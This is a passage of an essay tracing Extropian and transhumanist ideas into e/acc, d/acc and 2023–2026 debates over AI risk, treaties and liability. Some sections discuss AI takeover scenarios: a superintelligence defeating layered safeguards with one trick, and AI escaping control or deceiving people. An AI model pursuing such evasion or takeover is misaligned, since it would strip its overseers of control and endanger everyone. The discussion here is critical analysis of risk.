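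Gleiberman's claim that the worried transhumanists still wanted the technology is better supported. She quotes Bostrom saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence, and Nate Soares of MIRI in 2018 comparing never building AGI to being driven extinct by it. Anyone who believes that has reason both to protect AGI's reputation and to stop it from killing people, and either motive would lead them to call for safety.

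## 2022 to 2026: effective accelerationism and what it took from the Extropians

By 2022 the side of the old movement that worried about AI had donors, institutes and friends in the leading AI laboratories. That May a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced an opposing movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The name is a jab at effective altruism, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". But the founders were serious in their complaint that fear of the future had taken hold of the technology industry and might stop it from producing anything worthwhile.

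The label spread through social media profiles. Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley investor, and Garry Tan of the start-up programme Y Combinator had added "e/acc" to theirs by September 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). That December, *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* describes him as a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before starting his own computing company.

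### Physics, life and markets

On 10 July 2022, Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, published the fullest statement of e/acc's theory, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). *Notes* begins with "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.

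They attribute almost everything else to this tendency. Living things capture energy and copy themselves, and intelligence helps them do it faster. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. Verdon and Bayeslord think governments that try to steer this process rely on models far too simple for a chaotic system, so they would let people find out through markets what a new technology is good for. They expect the process to end in a "technocapital singularity", and they describe e/acc as faith in that outcome and an effort to bring it about sooner.

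As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains, the core of the theory is that a simple physical principle favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life over the alternatives. This claims much more than thermodynamics supports. The word "exponentially" does come from a real result: a process that produces total entropy S, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is e^S times as likely as its exact reverse. When S is 10, that is about 22,000 times as likely. This explains why nobody sees an egg unscramble. But the result can't be used to predict whether a cook will scramble an egg or poach it, because it compares a process only with its own reverse, not with the alternatives.

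Using up energy doesn't require intelligence either. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses. An e/acc supporter could compare power per kilogram instead. A person gives off several thousand times as much power per kilogram as the Sun, but a burning log gives off thousands of times as much as a person.

Verdon and Bayeslord also rely on Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology which implies that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. They therefore want as much variety and competition as possible. This reasoning can work for an investor who puts equal sums into a hundred start-ups. If ninety fail and ten each return twenty times what she put in, she doubles her money overall. But if each start-up also has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a way that destroys all the others, the chance that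 none of them does so is only 37 per cent. Selection improves a population by replacing the losers, but humanity has no replacement planet, so people can learn from competition between AI projects only if they survive the mistakes.

### "The will of the universe"

Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen. To get advice from it, Verdon and Bayeslord also need the premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe favours. They write of following the "will of the universe" but give no argument for doing so. One reader replied beneath the notes with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, on the grounds that the universe wants her nitrogen and phosphorus back for younger living things.

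Advice to follow a law of nature has another problem. If nothing can resist the drive towards greater intelligence, nobody needs to help it along, and a treaty against superhuman AI would be harmless. But if a treaty could stop it, people have a choice and need a reason to choose one future over another. The second law of thermodynamics can't be that reason, because a civilisation that paused AI for ten years would obey it as strictly as one that didn't.

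The obvious repair is to say that intelligence and consciousness are good and that more of them would be better. Plenty of people could accept this, but the physics then contributes very little, and Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed applies. To argue that a vast future justifies maximum speed, an e/acc supporter has to add that caution wouldn't make AI safer, that a delay would turn into permanent stagnation, or that the future could still be valuable without humanity.

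Verdon and Bayeslord suggest all three. They think civilisation is too complex for anyone to steer, but if nobody can predict where the process leads, they can't predict a good outcome either. They warn that keeping civilisation in "a static equilibrium" would be a catastrophic failure. That may be true, but a person can want to slow one technology for a decade without wanting civilisation to stand still.

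### Minds that need not be human

The suggestion about losing humanity is the most unsettling. Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They expect people to come to see attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that we would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its successors. We can be glad to exist, but that gave our ancestors no reason to welcome being replaced.

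Critics sometimes conclude that Verdon doesn't care what comes after us. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a defence of him that calls the accusation that he doesn't care about consciousness "literally entirely false". According to the same passage, one central disagreement is about "zombies", intelligent systems with no conscious experience. In 1970, Good imagined a world of zombies and gave it a value of zero. Verdon and Bayeslord see no need to worry, because they think zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

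They don't explain why. On their own theory, selection favors whatever captures resources. Bacteria have done that for more than three billion years, and most people assume bacteria feel nothing. If consciousness uses energy and adds nothing that an unconscious machine couldn't do, conscious minds would be at a disadvantage.

Whether the machines would be conscious matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much risk to accept. People who would count human extinction as a small loss if conscious machines survived could accept odds that would horrify everyone else. Their values would be unusual, but they might not be complacent. If the machines were not conscious, however, the loss would be enormous even by those values. Verdon and Bayeslord dismiss that possibility in one sentence, so this is where hope is most likely to have replaced evidence.

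They gave no probability of catastrophe in the notes. According to The New Atlantis, both have repeatedly said in public that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The musician Grimes warned the founders in March 2023 that they were frightening people into demanding regulation. So e/acc allows for engineering work to make AI safer but opposes most measures that would give engineers more time to do it.

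### Andreessen's essays and Washington

Marc Andreessen made the case for speed to a much larger audience. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he argued that it is a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill everyone, because AI is not alive and has no wants. This argument fits poorly with Verdon's theory, in which AI continues the evolutionary process that produced us. It also doesn't answer the argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind in 2002, since a machine that chooses actions by their predicted results can kill people without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense.

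That October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* quotes its phrases "techno-capital machine" and "upward spiral", and Mother Jones quotes its claim that "technological innovation in a market system is inherently philanthropic". Andreessen also wrote that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Goertzel had made a similar accusation on his grandmother's behalf in 2010. Neither man estimated how many deaths hurrying AI might cause.

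Andreessen also had a financial reason to dislike delay, since his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, thinks that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses. That may explain why investors found e/acc attractive, but it doesn't show that e/acc's arguments are wrong.

The movement soon reached Washington, where the non-profit Alliance for the Future brings together entrepreneurs, technologists and policy experts "to oppose the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. Verdon sits on its board. Tan had called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan, and supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll. But some of e/acc's leading figures backed Donald Trump in 2024, according to QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026),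 a repost of an essay from the magazine *Aeon*. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

It is hard to say how much of this e/acc caused. Investors in AI companies would have opposed regulation even without e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics, and a politician can want to build AI before China does without wanting machines to take humanity's place.

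### Is e/acc a revival of Extropianism?

In an October 2024 essay, summarised in a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Max More traces effective accelerationism (e/acc) at least partly to "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and to several singularitarian writers. He isn't a neutral judge. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly article, calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse" and describes More as guarding his own version of it. The evidence for his claim comes from people, words and arguments, and its quality is uneven.

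Perry Metzger, who chairs the Alliance for the Future, is a possible personal link between the Extropians and e/acc. The Alliance's biography describes him as a computer scientist, consultant and founder of an AI start-up, but doesn't mention the Extropians, so it establishes only his connection with e/acc. Jim O'Neill, an early supporter of e/acc, had run the SENS Research Foundation, which Aubrey de Grey co-founded to work on ageing. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a writer who became an Extropian in the 1990s reported "similar vibes" from e/acc and recognised in it everything he used to discuss on the old mailing lists. These cases show that e/acc appealed to some people with older transhumanist interests, but not that any Extropian helped to create it.

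The best verbal evidence of a debt to the Extropians is the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, which had raised $14.1 million by December 2023. More's newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, uses the same word. The Extropians had made a slogan of "extropy", so a founder who chose the name would probably have known of them. But the company proposed to build computers that exploit thermodynamics, so a word that sounds like the opposite of "entropic" would have suited it anyway. In the notes, Verdon and Bayeslord credit other people, including the British philosopher Nick Land, for the idea of capitalism as intelligence, but they don't mention More or the Extropians.

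More's principles of the 1990s and the notes of 2022 can also be compared point by point:

| Subject | Extropians | E/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Intelligence, lifespan and personal capacity should have no fixed limit | Civilisation should capture energy on ever larger scales, beyond the solar system |
| Control | Free people produce a better order than a planner can | Competing markets adapt better than governments can control them |
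| Optimism | A practical attitude that people should work by | Faith in a process of adaptation |
| Beneficiary | Individuals who choose to transform themselves | Intelligence in general, in whatever material |
| Ageing | A limit to overcome | Not discussed |

Effective accelerationists and the Extropians hold very similar views on growth and control. But both movements could have learned to distrust planners from the same libertarian economists, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that effective accelerationism descended from Extropianism.

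Verdon and Bayeslord say that their indifference to biology sets them apart from transhumanism, but More counts this claim among their errors, and he has a good case. His own 1990 definition of transhumanism called for the "continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human ...". Many Extropians hoped to move their minds into computers. Moravec, whose book the Extropians recommended, and the young Yudkowsky were even quite calm about machines replacing humans.

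E/acc breaks more clearly with the Extropians over what progress is for. More's definition also required "life-promoting principles and values" to guide the change, and life extension gave those values a specific beneficiary, the person who didn't want to die. An Extropian could ask whether a new machine would help that person, but someone who cares about the total amount of intelligence in the universe has no particular reason to. E/acc supporters often want longer lives for themselves. A critic quoted in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* says they see AI safety advocates as standing in the way of longevity, prosperity and settling the galaxy. But the hope for longer lives doesn't come from the theory in the notes, and it supports a different argument for haste, that people will die while they wait.

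Max More judged e/acc "more right than wrong" but criticised its instruction to follow the universe's will. He outlined a version centred on life extension, called long/acc, to supply what was missing. He also had reason to object to the instruction because he had earlier warned Extropians against passive faith. Verdon and Bayeslord were asking for faith in a cosmic process, although they also wanted people to work for it.

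### The Proactionary Principle

On policy, e/acc is closest to More's Proactionary Principle, which he proposed in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. The precautionary principle allows people to restrict a technology that threatens serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. More called that principle "disastrous" in a comment on The Roots of Progress. He values the freedom to innovate highly, and he thinks people who propose a restriction should judge the danger by science rather than public alarm, count the benefits that the restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. On his website, in *Strategic Philosopher*, he presents the Proactionary Principle as a way to balance risk, progress and individual rights.

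The principle corrects a real bias. If a regulator approves a drug that kills a thousand people, there will be an inquiry, but if she delays one that would have saved ten thousand, most of the families will never know. E/acc supporters make much the same complaint about AI regulation, and also believe people learn about a technology mainly by using it.

But requiring restrictions to be proportionate can also justify very strict ones. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, and a government that accepted this estimate could defend a long pause on More's own terms. It would also have to account for the cures that the pause delayed and consider whether the pause would work. People on both sides can therefore use the Proactionary Principle to weigh a restriction, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord object to over-regulation in general but propose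 no test for when a restriction is worthwhile. The principle is harder to apply to superhuman AI than to drugs, because there is much less scientific evidence about the probability of harm.

### Nick Land's darker version

E/acc's other main influence was Land, who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he explains his idea in terms of feedback. A governor on a steam engine slows the engine whenever it runs too fast. In a runaway process, by contrast, each increase causes a further one, and Land thought modernity was such a process. As it speeds up, people have less and less time to decide what to do about it. He compares the acceleration and the shrinking time for decisions to a hydrogen bomb, in which one blast crushes the fuel and sets off a much larger one.

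Vinge had also expected events to outrun human judgement, and it worried him. Land found no comfort for humanity in the process and didn't look for any. Ecstatic Integration, a newsletter, calls his accelerationism "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism" and quotes him as having no interest in human liberation. Verdon and Bayeslord kept his picture of capital as a growing intelligence that nobody controls, but they expected it to bring consciousness to the stars. Land described where the process was going without promising that anyone would like it, so Verdon and Bayeslord needed the claim about zombies to support their optimism.

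Xenogothic, who had taken part in the earlier debates about accelerationism, was not impressed by e/acc. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces a tweet in which Tan explained that e/acc was based on technological optimism and a concern for "human abundance". This confirmed Xenogothic's suspicion that e/acc was merely "a centrist accelerationism". The word "accelerationism" also has a left-wing history. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), Noys says he coined it, and he defines it as a movement to embrace technology and break through to a future after capitalism. Noys was a critic of that movement, whose goal was nearly the opposite of Andreessen's.

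### d/acc: speed for the defence

Verdon describes e/acc as a framework that others can "fork", or copy and change, as programmers do with a project. By September 2023 there were enough versions for one Twitter user to joke about naming ten, in a tweet that appears in Studio Dirt. The most substantial version came that November from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency. Turing Church notes that he called it d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", though Buterin also used it for "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential".

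Buterin shared e/acc's enthusiasm for technology in general and its suspicion of concentrated power. But he thought AI was different from other inventions, because it could surpass human minds and replace us as the dominant species. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics and better cryptography against hackers, rather than speed up everything. Like Vinge and Kurzweil, he also hoped that people might keep up with AI by connecting it more closely to their brains.

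This is close to the differential technological development that Bostrom proposed in 2002, with more distrust of governments. It also shares the difficulty that Kurzweil acknowledged about defensive AI, which is that speeding up only the defence gets harder as the AI becomes more general. Buterin went further in January 2025, when he described an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 per cent for a year or two, though he would try legal liability for AI developers and users first. He was willing to discuss such a measure even though his hopes for technology were as large as those of most e/acc supporters.

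### One ideology with two moods?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, journalists described the dispute as a battle between effective altruists and accelerationists. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the two sides are "about an inch apart" and that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". Both look forward to superintelligence, the conquest of death and a vast civilisation in space, but they disagree about how dangerous it is to get there.

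Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the shared ideology TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern hope for merging with machines and spreading through space, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. In a 2024 paper they traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that they drive the race to build AGI. In a passage that Mindplex quotes, Torres explains the connection by saying that the most straightforward way to reach the movements' utopia "is by building superintelligent AGI".

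Much of this history is right, as the careers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom show. An outsider who hears only that one side fears AI and the other loves it will miss how much they have in common. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, accepts that the concept can help confused readers see this common ground. It mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them, when many effective altruists, for example, accept some of the arguments and reject others.

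The bundle has also changed. The interviewer for Mindplex, who used to edit the transhumanist magazine *h+*, told Torres that this was not the transhumanism he had known between 2007 and 2010, and Torres agreed. The link with eugenics is harder to assess as an objection. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a eugenicist, but that shared origin doesn't show whether an argument about machines is sound.

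A small disagreement about the destination can also be a large one in practice. Yudkowsky would have governments threaten to bomb data centres, while Verdon opposes much milder regulation. If Torres is right that they want nearly the same future, how much they hope for can't explain why Yudkowsky is terrified and Verdon isn't. The difference must come from their other beliefs, such as whether intelligence brings good values with it, whether people can correct their mistakes in time, or whether a universe without us would be much of a loss.

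## 2023 to 2026: where the veterans of the movement stand now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building a superintelligence with current techniques would almost certainly cause human extinction. They call the competition to build it a "suicide race", according to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025).

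New Statesman (2025) places the book in the last of three stages in Yudkowsky's thinking, in which he rejects the possibility of ever aligning AI with human values. This overstates his view a little, because in January 2026 he still thought that much more intelligent humans might manage it. Transformer's *Book Review* compares him to a figure from Greek tragedy, because his warnings about the power of AI proved intoxicating as well as alarming.

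The title is deliberately blunt. Astral Codex Ten explains that some people who worry about AI prefer a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedging and may respond to a clear warning. Both groups also believe what they say.

Lawfare considers the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If a reader gives the pessimistic answer to each question an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier pessimistic answers are right, the chance that all three are right is 51 per cent. That would justify drastic measures, but it is far from the near-certainty in the title. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than its authors'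 earlier writing.

*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including a singularity in 2021, which he soon changed to 2025. These failures are a good reason to distrust his dates and some reason to distrust his confidence. But the book's main claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, whenever that might be, so a missed date can't refute it.

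### The debate of 9 January 2026

Yudkowsky defended this claim in an online discussion with More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and Oxford researcher who had also been active on the Extropians' list. Vita-More had complained in her invitation that public debate about AI had shrunk to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". Nobody on the panel seems to have defended unquestioned acceleration. An open supporter of fast AI wrote the Mindplex account. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, is more detailed, and the two largely agree on what each speaker wanted.

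More asked whether Yudkowsky expected disaster only from today's language models or from any superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that any "black box", a system whose makers can't see how it reaches its decisions, would cause much the same problems. He had little faith in research that tries to look inside such systems. He compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, when the alien is smarter than you and still getting smarter. He had once hoped a transparent design would be safe, but after watching how people handled opaque systems, he doubted they would manage even that.

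More found the book compelling as a story but not as a proof. He didn't see why many AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people, or why none of them would settle for a compromise. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a machine with one goal would. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many different things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars.

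If ten AIs have different aims but all need land and energy, people may still be in the way of all ten. More's point is stronger if some of the AIs care about people and are powerful enough to protect them. The dispute then returns to whether anyone can build even one such AI.

Sandberg pointed out that natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it produced humans, who want many other things. He suggested that AI might also turn out richer than its makers intended. Yudkowsky answered that nature is wonderful but also horrifying. The example supports Yudkowsky's side too, because people use contraception, and a designer who wanted only more genes would see humans as a design that got out of control.

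More's main argument was that people are already dying of ageing and that AGI might save them. The argument works only if AGI would probably not kill the same people sooner. Building it would not save them if Yudkowsky is right about the odds, but a ban could let a great many people die unnecessarily if More is right. Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is mostly true of this argument, although people who agreed on the odds could still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

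### Safeguards with holes

Sandberg thought that layers of imperfect protection might be good enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a danger gets through only where the holes line up. If a company has five safeguards that fail independently and each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions, only one dangerous action in 100,000 gets past all five. But if a system attempts 100,000 such actions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Sandberg conceded that such protection would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers.

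Yudkowsky wasn't interested in approximate safety, and pointed out that his book's title doesn't say that AI might kill you. The best argument for his position is that safeguards may not fail independently. A machine that understood all five safeguards could look for a single trick that defeats them all. If it found one, the five together would protect people hardly better than a single safeguard.

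Layers are much more useful against dangers that people can survive and learn from. Sandberg gave the example of computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep roughly under control without a central authority. He thought nuclear weapons do need central control, and that AI might lie between the two. According to Mindplex, the panel also discussed a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI.

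In the near term, Sandberg was more worried about people misusing AI. He said he had come close to making a bioweapon with the help of a language model, and that a biosecurity researcher who at first dismissed the story went pale on hearing more. Yudkowsky cited "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The law is a joke, but it implies an alarming increase in the number of people who could do so. If IQ followed a perfect bell curve, about 250,000 people alive today would score 160 or more, and about 3.4 million would score 150 or more. A fall in the required IQ from 160 to 150 would take fifteen years and multiply the number of people capable of destroying the world by nearly fourteen.

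### A treaty and how to enforce it

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He gave the example of North Korea defying a ban agreed by the United States and China. He said the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than they fear nuclear weapons. He would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

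Sandberg didn't find the idea fanciful. He said dull treaty documents that hardly anyone reads strongly influence what states do. He worried more about detection, because enriching uranium takes enormous plants, while AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient. If the hardware needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors can spot a building full of chips from the air, but not 100 chips in a cupboard. A treaty that covers only large data centres would therefore only delay the problem, unless governments also restricted research.

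Max More objected that preventing AI everywhere would require so much control from above that it would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute made a related objection in a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes. He argued that a pause would raise the chance of a single superintelligence dominating the world, which he considers the greatest danger. This could happen if law-abiding projects stopped and one secret project didn't. Yudkowsky can answer that one AI without friendly goals would be fatal whether or not it had competitors.

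### Better humans first

Yudkowsky was most hopeful about making humans more intelligent. Sandberg has long championed whole brain emulation, a form of mind uploading, and Yudkowsky thought it might work if the people were careful enough. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would alter one of the group, observe the result, and continue step by step until they were intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. He said that many humans start out friendly and you can tell whether they stay that way as you make them smarter, but you can't tell whether a young AI that says the right things today will be friendly later.

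Vinge considered the same route in 1993 and worried that humans carry habits from millions of years of deadly competition. Yudkowsky's plan is also slow, so it depends on the treaty lasting long enough for someone to carry it out.

Vita-More rejected his picture of the problem. On the website of her Human+ AI Project, she argues that paperclip maximisers and black boxes are poor metaphors to base an argument on, because they imply rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. She thinks they make a possible outcome seem inevitable. In the debate she favoured merging with AI and "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences that machines express. "We're all good people," she told the others, adding that they had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned. But the four of them have similar powers and can walk away from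 an argument, which may not be true of people and a superintelligence.

### Fourteen names from the list

A panel of four friends is a poor sample of the movement's veterans. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of eleven notable members, which was not compiled to support a claim about AI risk. The table covers those eleven and the other three speakers from the January panel.

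| Member | Early hope | Latest view of AI risk | Preferred policy | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence as fast as possible and an end to death | Extinction almost certain with current methods | An enforced treaty, and more intelligent humans first | 2025, 2026 |
| Bostrom | Very long lives and a vast future in space | A substantial risk that may be worth taking | Mostly an early launch, counting only people now alive | 2026 |
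| Kurzweil | Much longer lives and a merger with machines | Real perils, with far more good than harm expected | Continue and build defences | 2017, 2024 |
| More | An indefinite lifespan | Above zero, but the case for certain doom is unproven | Legal liability and insurance, without a central AI regulator | 2023, 2026 |
| Vita-More | Human enhancement | Possible, but wrongly treated as inevitable | Adaptive, two-way alignment and merging with AI | 2026 |
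| Sandberg | Human minds copied into computers | Real, with misuse the more concrete danger | Layered safeguards | 2026 |
| Finney | Computers that multiply problem-solving ability | Died in 2014 | | |
| Minsky | Machines that think | Died in 2016 | | |
| Assange, Dai, Drexler, Hanson, Huffman, Szabo | Not classified | Not counted | Not counted | |

All six people counted began with large hopes. One now wants to stop everyone from building superintelligence. The other five would let development continue, with very different amounts of caution, and none rules out a disaster. These six are only half of the twelve living members, and counting the other six could easily change the proportions.

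Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* calls Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing "a striking evolution in his thinking", but in it he left the interests of future generations for later work. He had already written in 2003 that counting only existing people favours speed.

### What More would do instead of a ban

In 2023 Max More published an essay on "existential opportunity", to which the futurist David Wood replied. According to Wood's *The rise of AI* (2023), the essay listed eight things that must all be true before AI can destroy us. For example, the AI must have real intelligence, be able to act in the world, escape control, improve itself and deceive people. If each of the eight has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all eight is only 0.4 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 43 per cent, so fairly small changes in the inputs can make the result reassuring or terrifying.

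Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways, such as a design flaw, a hacker or a clash with other AIs, so the chances should accumulate. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a 19 per cent chance that at least one happens. More replied that this point made him think most. He had been uneasy about the multiplication himself, and agreed that Wood's method made sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to judge the specific scenario of a machine taking over.

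More also denied wanting the benefits as fast as possible. He wanted courts to hold makers and users of AI accountable through liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance, and said these measures would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central department of AI because he thought companies capture regulators and regulators have bad incentives. He cited the American nuclear regulator as a classic example.

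Liability is a sensible tool when an AI gives bad medical advice, because the victim can sue and the maker has a reason to be careful. It works badly for the largest risks. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that in court, whether it harms a million people or everyone, and after an extinction nobody is left to sue. Compulsory insurance would partly help, since an insurer might refuse to cover a reckless project, but no insurer could pay for losses on that scale.

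More has also become less confident that AI will save anyone soon. His old friend Giulio Prisco, another veteran of the list, has moved in the opposite direction. Prisco says in *A conversation with Max More* that he used to find the Extropians' timelines unrealistic and is now far more optimistic, while More doubts that current designs will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. More recommends "biostasis", his word for cryonics, because breakthroughs may come too late for his generation.

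If he is right, his argument from ageing is less urgent, because pausing a technology that wasn't going to cure ageing soon would sacrifice few of the lives he wants to save. A pause would also prevent less danger, since AI that can't solve ageing probably won't take over the world soon.

### Goertzel at the dial

Goertzel still wants to build AGI faster. In Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he gave the probability of doom as "π percent", because he thinks nobody can estimate it rationally and pi is a nice number. He expects human-level AGI by 2029 and a significantly superhuman machine within six to twelve months after that. He says superintelligence might become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but he has tried and failed to convince himself of this.

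Goertzel's hopes are much the same as in 2010, but he has become somewhat convinced that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2000. Liron Shapira, who was interviewing Goertzel, pointed out that a dangerous AI may be worth trying if civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe without AI, but that people should be more careful if the chance is only 10 per cent. Goertzel said he hadn't tried to calculate the chance and didn't need to, because the answer "wouldn't change my actions in life in any way". In 1998 Yudkowsky had also made plans that didn't depend on the odds. Goertzel may be right that the chance is very hard to know, but that is a poor reason to ignore it.

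Shapira then asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that could halve the time every research group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel would turn it up. He expects to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and he would still be first if everyone doubled their speed. But the dial would also halve his lead. If he were four years from AGI and his nearest rival were six, turning it up would put them two and three years away, cutting his lead from two years to one. He thinks the most dangerous period is between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when leaders such as Trump, Xi and Putin might each use an early AGI for their own purposes. A shorter lead would give him less time to get through that period before they have an AGI.

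He describes himself as "more d/acc than e/acc" and does not want every kind of AI to speed up. His hope depends on the first AGI being a decentralised system built by people who care about everyone's good.

### Curing ageing without superintelligence

Some longevity advocates now think their work could make AI safer. Wood is the part-time executive director of de Grey's Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, named after the point at which medicine adds years to people's lives faster than they live them. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who see no hope of curing ageing accept more risk from AI, and that visible progress against ageing would make them accept less. He says he has often heard the argument that a misaligned AI might kill everyone, but ageing certainly will.

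The foundation's remedy is an experiment on ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months. The researchers try to at least double the time the mice have left. In human terms, people treated at 50 would live to 110 on average instead of 80. A first trial combined four treatments, whose effects added up but fell short of the target. The second will combine eight. Wood thinks what is missing is data from experiments like these, which today's AI can already help to analyse.

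Wood's hypothesis fits the argument that success in anti-ageing medicine should make people more careful about AI. However, the evidence for it as a claim about psychology is thin, since it consists mainly of conversations, and Wood ends by asking readers to donate to his own foundation. He also accepts that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries drive AI developers, and anti-ageing results in mice will not change those motives.

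De Grey is enthusiastic about AI as a laboratory tool. One topic in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Future of Aging*, an introduction to an interview with him, is how AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, is speeding up work on ageing. This kind of hope doesn't require a superintelligence, so a person who holds it can support today's AI and still want development to stop well short of anything that could take over.

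### A hopeful builder from outside the list

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has hopes for AI similar to those expressed on the Extropians' list, though he did not come out of that community. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. At Davos, in a discussion published by the World Economic Forum, he said that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases, but that it also brought "immense and grave risks".

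Amodei set out those risks in a later essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", which covers misaligned AI, misuse, the concentration of power, job losses and dangers nobody has thought of. The mathematician Olle Häggström praised him for speaking openly but disliked his conclusion. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei insists pushing ahead is the only option, and dismisses the theoretical case for doom by saying that people who don't build AI every day misjudge how often neat arguments fail. Häggström replied that if Amodei has learned something reassuring in the laboratory, he should say what it is.

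Amodei's company, Anthropic, is trying to build the kind of AI he warns about. According to Häggström's description of the two essays, Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" soon after Anthropic got AI to improve itself, perhaps as early as late 2026 but maybe a few years later.

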